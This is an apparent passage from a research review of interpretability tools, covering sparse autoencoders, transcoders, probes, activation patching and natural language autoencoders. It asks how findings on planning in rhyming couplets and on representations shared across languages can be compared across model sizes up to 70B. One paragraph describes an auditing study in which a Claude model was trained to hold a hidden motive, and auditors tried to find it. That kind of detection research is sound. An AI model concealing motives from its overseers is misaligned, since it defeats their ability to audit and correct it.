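A comparison sometimes has to use a base model's SAE on a tuned model. Lieberum and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, which found that base-model SAEs also reconstruct the tuned model's activations faithfully. In a test by He and colleagues with 4,000 chat histories and Llama 3.1 8B, the 128k SAE at layer 15 raised the tuned model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text. They think the increase was smaller because predicting chat text is less sensitive to reconstruction errors, and they don't conclude that the SAE fits the tuned model better. The last-layer SAEs were an exception and transferred badly.

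Even when loss rises only slightly, different latents may be active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and ran the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on it before and after. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the latents of the 256k SAE had a similarity of only 0.56. At layer 7, the similarity between latents was 0.87.

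Part of the contrast may come from how similarity is measured. Activation vectors often share a large component, which keeps their cosine similarity high, while an SAE subtracts a bias before it computes its latents. A small change in an activation can also push a latent across its threshold and switch it on or off. Adding random noise to the base model's activations, equal in size to the change from tuning, would show how much the latents change without any training. Until someone runs that test, it is risky to assume that a base model and a tuned one differ as much in what they represent as they do in their latents.

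### Two SAEs for the same model

Two SAEs with the same width, L0 and training text can still have different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of latents that met this threshold was 42% for SAEs with 32k latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131k latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

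The Llama SAEs were also four times as wide, so these two results don't establish that larger models have less consistent features. Within Pythia, overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased either the width or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. When they trained nine SAEs on the same MLP, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched latents could be explained well, so one SAE can lack an interpretable latent that another run would have found.

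In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of runs. The table shows the share of unstable latents in three models.

| Model and layer | Width 16k | Width 64k |
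|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The same increase in width made the latents slightly more stable across seeds in GPT-2 and far less stable in Pythia-160M. Researchers therefore can't assume that the seed has the same effect in one model as in another.

Unstable latents seem to matter less than would be expected from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity, and removing the unstable ones still affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words. Together they span similar directions in every run, so different SAEs may be dividing up the same information in different ways. Comparing only stable latents would remove much of the noise,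 but identifying them takes several runs, and most public suites have only one run of each dictionary.

The amount of training also affects overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which used a stricter matching standard, the share of latents that matched between seeds rose with training and reached about 20% after 200 million activations. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting.

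Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. The shared seed may make latents in neighbouring layers look more alike than they would in independently trained SAEs.

Researchers can't compare decoder directions between models whose activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so they have to run both models on the same text and match latents by when they activate. If 35% of latents match between a small and a large model, but only 40% match between two SAEs for the small model, then 35% is close to the highest match rate this method could show.

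### What interpretability scores can't show

A researcher might compare how interpretable latents are instead of matching them, scoring each latent by how well a language model predicts its activity from an explanation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this method on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that replaced every token with fresh random noise scored close to chance.

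The scores also rose with model size in both random and trained networks. Heap and colleagues set each SAE's width at 64 times the length of the activation vector, so larger models had wider SAEs. They suspect that latents in wider SAEs are more specific, which makes their activity easier to predict. A finding that larger models have more interpretable latents could therefore be due entirely to SAE width.

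This doesn't make SAEs useless. A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, so a latent for a particular word may correctly describe what little the network does. Heap and colleagues also found that the variety of tokens a latent responds to better distinguishes trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random models they stay tied to one or a few.

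Gerasimov and colleagues also found that SAEs for a trained GPT-2 had many latents that reappeared across seeds, while SAEs for a random GPT-2 had very few. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random one-layer models. That is compatible with the newer Pythia result, because the gap there was larger in the smaller models.

These replies give good reasons to think that SAEs pick up something models have learned, but they don't show that the scores are a sound way to compare models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the SAE partly random instead, by fixing its directions or activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73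 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A gap of 0.03 between two models' SAEs in interpretability or concept detection is no larger than the gap between a trained SAE and a partly random one.

### The closest matches for Llama 3.3 70B

The best public match for Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B is a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B offers a second comparison, within the Llama family.

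| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the SAE | Goodfire | Google | Goodfire |
| Layer, counted from zero | 19 of 32 | 40 of 62 | 50 of 80 |
| Share of layers completed | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Width | not in the announcement | 64k | 64k |
| L0 | 91 | 150 (target) | 121 |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | pretraining text, then chats with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
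| Latents removed | about 30% | none reported | about 3.5% |

All three SAEs read the residual stream of an instruction-tuned model. The 27B and 70B SAEs also match in width and are close in relative depth. But the models come from different companies, with different pretraining data and chat training, so even a perfect pair of SAEs couldn't show that model size caused a difference between the models.

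Comparing SAEs of equal width also favours Gemma. Its activation vectors have 5,376 dimensions and Llama's have 8,192, so the Gemma SAE has about 12 latents per dimension and the Llama SAE has eight. The Gemma SAE also uses about a quarter more latents per token. If Llama appears to have fewer latents for some concept, these differences between the SAEs could easily be the reason.

Llama's SAE was trained only on chats, which may give Llama an advantage on some subjects. The SAE could have more latents for chatbot behaviour and fewer for subjects that users rarely bring up. Google's SAE also benefits from Matryoshka training.

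For harmful content, the comparison is unsafe without the latents that Goodfire removed, since a missing latent for violent crime says nothing about Llama.

The removal of latents is a bigger problem in the pair of Llama SAEs, though they match better in other ways. They have the same maker, the same training text and almost the same relative depth. If they started with equal widths, about 70% of the original latents remain in the 8B's SAE and 96.5% in the 70B's, so the 70B's SAE would have 38% more latents even if the models themselves did not differ. The effect on latents in use is probably smaller, since some of the removed ones were dead.

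The size of the 8B model's SAE file would show whether the two SAEs have the same width. A 64k SAE for 4,096-dimensional activations takes up 2.1 GB at 32-bit precision. At that width, the 8B's SAE would have 16 latents per activation dimension, twice as many as the 70B's. The 8B model is from Llama 3.1 and the 70B from Llama 3.3, so their chat training may differ as well as their size.

### Controls for a sound comparison

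A fair test of Gemma 3 27B against Llama 3.3 70B would start by running both on the same conversations and measuring FVU and delta loss for each SAE. A researcher can then pick the Google SAE for layer 40 whose reconstruction quality is closest to that of Goodfire's SAE, and repeat the comparison with the 64k SAE. Delta loss needs careful interpretation because the same increase may mean more for a model that already predicts text better.

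Repeating the comparison at the other Gemma widths would provide a further check. If Gemma's 64k dictionary has fewer latents for a concept than Llama's, but its 256k dictionary has more, the result depends on the choice of dictionary. Grouping latents with Chanin and colleagues' method would also keep a concept that is split across several latents from being counted more than once.

SAEs trained with several random seeds are harder to find. Gemma Scope 2 includes only a few, and Llama 3.3 70B has none. But most of the compute for training a new SAE at layer 50 of Llama would go into running the model, so training five SAEs from one pass would take only about a third more compute than training one. Comparing the five would show how much a count varies by chance and which latents are stable across seeds. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of an interpretability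 score doesn't depend on what the model learned.

Finally, the comparison needs a check that uses no dictionary. A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can train a linear probe at the same relative depth in each model to test whether the model represents it. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. If probes work equally well in both models but only one has a matching latent, the difference probably lies in the dictionaries.

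A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Removing the probe's direction from each model's activations and checking whether the model's answers change would test for this.

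## Comparisons of model size made with open dictionaries

Few researchers have used open dictionaries to compare models of different sizes. Most of these comparisons are about planning, following Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. The largest model compared has 14 billion parameters. Researchers have studied larger models, up to Llama 3.1 70B, with methods that need no dictionary.

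### Planning in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that suit it (backward planning). For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but this is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would come next anyway.

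The simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to represent "accountant" before writing it. The test has 458 such descriptions, and about three-quarters need "a". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, so the informative cases are those that need "an".

| Qwen3 model | Wrote "an" where needed | Latents for the planned word |
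|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | seldom any active |
| 4B and 8B | sometimes, and more often in the 8B | far fewer active when the model was wrong than when it was right |
| 14B | more than 80% of the time | many active in both cases |

Even the smaller models often named the intended word when given the right article, so they did not fail for lack of knowledge. In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models subtracted correctly but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 8B and 14B models made no mistakes on that test. A Spanish version with "el" and "la" worked less well. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning latents.

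Latents counted as planning latents if they were active at the last token of a prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of their ten strongest examples. Setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random active latents didn't help.

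A latent for "accountant" might promote "an" only because its decoder direction resembles the one for "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other latents fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planning latents must work partly through other latents, such as ones that make the model say "an".

All the transcoders in this study have 163,840 latents, regardless of model size. That is 80 latents per dimension of the activation vector for the 1.7B and 40 for the 8B. If this distorts the count of planning latents, it should make the smaller models look better, but the trend goes the other way. Differences in how well the transcoders reconstruct each model could still affect the count, but they can't explain the trend in the models' answers, which Hanna and Ameisen measured without any dictionary.

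Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model completed about 60% of the couplets with a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the latents for the first line's rhyme sound at the end of that line and activated those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test backward planning, they took second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model fill it in. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the words in the steered lines did little to prepare for that rhyme.

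The attribution graphs suggest how the larger models rhyme without planning the whole line. As the second line nears its end, latents for "near the end of a line" activate and make the model attend to the end of the first line. This carries the rhyme sound forward before the model generates the last word. In a small minority of couplets, the graphs also contain latents for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated these word-specific latents in unrelated stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

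The available transcoders, which Hanna helped make, stop at 14B, so the study tested only the behaviour of Qwen3 32B. The trend could continue beyond 14B, but the "a" and "an" test would be a poor way to find out because the 14B model already does well on it. Models have much more room to improve on couplets.

SAEs now cover part of that gap. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list SAEs by Adam Karvonen for middle layers of Qwen3 1.7B (layer 14), 8B (layer 18), 14B (layer 20) and 32B (layer 32). Researchers can't use these SAEs to draw attribution graphs, but could use them to check whether the 32B model has more latents for planned words at its middle layer than the smaller models do.

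### A small Gemma model plans in code but not in a couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope's SAEs for MLP outputs to look for planning in one small model, Gemma 2 2B. Their test requires a latent that promotes a word appearing later in the output. Suppressing that latent must remove the later word and change both the next token and at least one token on the way to that word.

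The tuned model received the same first line that Anthropic had given Haiku, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no latent passed the test. Latents that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, which suggests that the model chose the rhyme only then.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second value in each item, which meant writing an index of 1 near the end of the line. A latent for "1" was already active when the model chose between a comma and a closing bracket much earlier in the line. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this latent, the model closed the bracket and its program failed.

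Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of the 60 programming tasks that the tuned model solved as planning and 11 as improvisation. The rest fit neither label. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes planned for the wrong token, so they think instruction tuning improves a planning ability that the base model already has.

The couplet result is weak evidence of a size-related difference between Gemma and Haiku, because it comes from one prompt and the two dictionaries are very different. The Gemma SAEs have about 430,000 latents across all 26 layers, compared with 30 million in Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), so they may lack a latent for the planned word. They were also trained on the base model but applied to the tuned one.

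Nainani and colleagues didn't train their own SAEs, and they chose Gemma 2 2B mainly because it already had them for every layer. They plan to move to larger Gemma models. Gemma Scope already covers every layer of Gemma 2 9B. That model would be a particularly good choice because experiments without dictionaries suggest that it handles rhymes more like Haiku does.

Some of Anthropic's findings seem to carry over to small models more easily. In a 2025 joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reported replications and extensions of the work on attribution graphs. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, though Claude is much larger.

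### Steering 23 models without a dictionary

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, replaced the dictionary with steering vectors. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its activations over 85 first lines of each kind and took

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}).$$

They then added $s$ to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. This takes far less compute than training transcoders, so they could test 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

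Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed; the exceptions were a few models that were poor at rhyming. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new ending. If the remaining words lead towards a rhyme, the new ending should often rhyme with the deleted first line. All 23 models produced such rhymes more often than chance. Larger models and tuned models generally did better, but the researchers conclude that planning begins at 1B parameters or below.

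This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in couplets even at 14B, but the two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model towards the new rhyme, which may have left little for the words in between to add. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight effect of those words could show up. Running both tests on the same Qwen3 outputs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

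### Patching in models up to 70B

The largest open model in any of these studies is Llama 3.1 70B, one of 14 models that Ma and Rui (2026) tested in *Where's the Plan?* They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on one first line that ends in "fright" and another that ends in "fear", then replaces the activation at one token of the "fright" run with the one from the "fear" run. If the model's second line now rhymes with "fear", the model uses information from that token.

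The table shows how often the second line took the copied rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced one token's activations at every layer.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

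A high figure for the last word alone isn't evidence of planning, because changing that word would also affect a model that only retrieves the rhyme from "fright" at the end of the second line. The line break is more informative because it doesn't contain the rhyming word. A model can only use the rhyme there if it has already moved the information forward, as Haiku did.

Only Gemma 3 27B did this. In its early layers, changing the last word had a large effect and changing the line break had almost none. Around layer 30, these effects reversed. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information between the two tokens. Sending the new rhyme through these heads alone changed the result 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

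Model size alone doesn't explain the effect at the line break. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B but shows almost no effect, while Maar and colleagues found one in the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Tokenization may contribute, since Gemma treats a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B also splits them and shows no effect.

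The patching rates come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. Patching the line break also leaves the original rhyming word in place, so a model that uses both tokens could still follow the original word. Still, an effect of only 2% suggests that Llama relies almost entirely on the rhyming word itself. Ma and Rui got the same result when they repeated the test with steering vectors on the largest model in each family.

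Gemma 3 12B and 27B would be well suited to a follow-up with dictionaries because Gemma Scope 2 has matching transcoders for both. Attribution graphs could show whether the 27B has latents at the line break for specific words, such as "rabbit", or only for rhyme sounds, and what the 12B has instead.

### Why probes can overstate planning

Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at a single token, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. They measured planning as the probe's accuracy at the line break minus its accuracy at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest value of this difference at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest models.

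The patching results show that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B do not plan more than smaller models in their families, at least at the line break, although the probes alone suggest that planning increases with size in all three families. The two models' activations at the line break contain information about the rhyme, but changing those activations hardly affects what the models write.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar problem in another task. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from activations at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. But when Hanna and Ameisen copied in the activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

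Probes also detect only the concepts researchers choose to test. If Llama 3.1 70B prepared for a rhyme in a way Ma and Rui didn't test for, their probes would miss it. Patching shows whether an activation affects the output but not which concepts in it are responsible, since it replaces all of them at once. A dictionary could have separate latents for "rabbit" and the sound "-it", which researchers could change separately.

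### Shared structure between languages

Open dictionaries provide less evidence on the other Claude finding, that a larger model shares more latents between languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to control the mix of languages. The models came in two sizes, one with four layers and 68.5 million parameters and the other with 12 layers and 177.6 million. Models of both sizes were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. The team trained CLTs for these models and included Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

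They score each latent by how evenly it responds to the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of its active passages that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l.$$

A latent that responds only to English scores 0, one that responds equally to English and French but to nothing else scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. Each language had the same number of passages, so a high score doesn't just reflect which language is most common.

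In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the first layers, higher in the middle and lower again towards the end. This pattern appeared for every mix of languages and in Llama 3.2 1B. It also appeared in a model trained without English, so the shared middle layers don't depend on English being dominant. Claude Haiku has the same pattern, and finding it in these other models is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to Claude.

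In the four-layer model, all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum size for shared middle layers to form. However, the training text also differed, since the four-layer model was trained on simple stories and the 12-layer models on web pages. With only four layers, the model also has little room for separate early, middle and late stages.

These results show where languages share latents, but not whether sharing keeps increasing with model size, because the largest model studied has only about a billion parameters. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own CLTs, so they could balance the languages in the training data. Public dictionaries are rarely trained on data balanced this way, but training new CLTs would be hard to extend to large models.

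*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses existing SAEs, mainly EleutherAI's for Llama 3.2 1B. It repeats some experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B to see whether the findings hold for those models.

| Model | Width per layer | Activation function | Training text for the SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131k | TopK, with 32 active | multilingual |
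| Gemma 2 2B | 65k | JumpReLU | mainly English |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131k | JumpReLU | mainly English |

The three sets of SAEs can be used to check whether language-specific latents exist in more than one model, but they are a poor basis for measuring the effect of model size. If the 1B had more latents for Thai than the 9B, the multilingual text used to train its SAEs could easily be the reason. Even between the two Gemma models, the SAE width doubles.

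Repeating Anthropic's overlap test on the Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2 would be a much better comparison, and could track the trend up to 27B parameters. No public suite could be used to extend it to 70B.

Patching could provide some evidence at 70B without more SAEs. A researcher could take a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small" and replace the activation for "small" with the one for "hot" from an English prompt. If the model then answered "cold" in French, the two languages would probably share a representation of temperature at that layer. However, this would give a yes or no for each concept, not the proportion of all active latents that two languages have in common.

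### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. It uses two trained copies of the model under study. The verbalizer generates an explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor predicts the original activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to an accurate reconstruction, so no one has to label activations by hand.

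The text explanation is easier to read than a list of active latents, but it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the explanation quotes a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the input. Readers can catch this kind of mistake by checking the input, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check, so Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other means.

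The explanations contain useful information. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive and tested whether an auditor could discover it without seeing the training data that caused it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The method also found "rabbit" in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before it reached the end of a rhyming line. This suggests that the newer model also represents rhymes in advance, but one example isn't enough to tell whether it does so more than Haiku.

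Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia's public demo, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes the Gemma and Llama versions. Each reads one layer, layer 41 in Gemma and layer 53 in Llama, counting from zero. Both layers are about two-thirds of the way through their models, so the two NLAs are well matched for a comparison.

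A researcher could give both models the same first lines and read the explanations at the line break. Lin and Chanin report a default limit of 120 requests per hour, each for up to 16 tokens, so 200 couplets would take less than two hours per model. The probe results suggest that explanations for both models might mention the rhyme. However, only Gemma seems to use the rhyme at that token, and the researcher would still need patching to find this difference because the explanations wouldn't show it.

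NLAs are even less suited to measuring how much a model's representations are shared between languages. Similar explanations of an English paragraph and its French translation could mean that the model represents both in the same way, or that the verbalizer described two different representations in the same words. NLAs also have no latents to count, so they provide no direct equivalent of the overlap that Anthropic measured in Haiku.

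NLAs also need much more computation than an already trained SAE. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft's *NLA Models* lists a verbalizer with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion, together about 110 times the size of Goodfire's 1.1-billion-parameter SAE for the same model. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it explains. Covering every layer this way would be impractical, so NLAs don't solve the problem of missing layers at 70B.

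Verbalizers may make existing SAEs more useful. Lin and Chanin gave the Gemma verbalizer a latent's direction in place of an activation, and the verbalizer sometimes produced a reasonable label. They don't know why this works and describe the experiment as very unscientific. If the method proves reliable, it could help label the many latents that have no published explanation.

A related experiment suggests a new way to match latents between models whose activation vectors differ in length. *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, a LessWrong post, describes fitting a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B to layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, using it to translate the directions of 45 Qwen latents, and having Gemma's verbalizer explain them. The explanations were much closer to those from Qwen's own verbalizer than explanations of random directions were. The test was small, but if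 the method holds up, researchers could match latents by meaning as well as by when they activate.

### The Jacobian lens and circuits made of neurons

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects later layers, also works without a dictionary and is available for models much larger than 70B. None of the studies described here on planning or on concepts shared between languages used it, so it adds no evidence yet about either at 70B. The lens could show that an activation at the line break tends to promote "rabbit" later, but it wouldn't divide the activation into separate latents, so a researcher couldn't use it to count the concepts two languages share.

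Researchers can also draw whole circuits from a model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough for a circuit.

Every open model comes with its neurons, so this method needs no SAE suite and covers every layer. It would also avoid differences in SAE width, L0 and training text when comparing an 8B model with a 70B one. The larger model still has more neurons, and even a small circuit can be hard to interpret if its neurons are polysemantic. Hanna and Ameisen suggest using neurons to compare model families that lack transcoders. Llama 3.1 70B would be a good first model, since the patching results already show which token its rhymes depend on.
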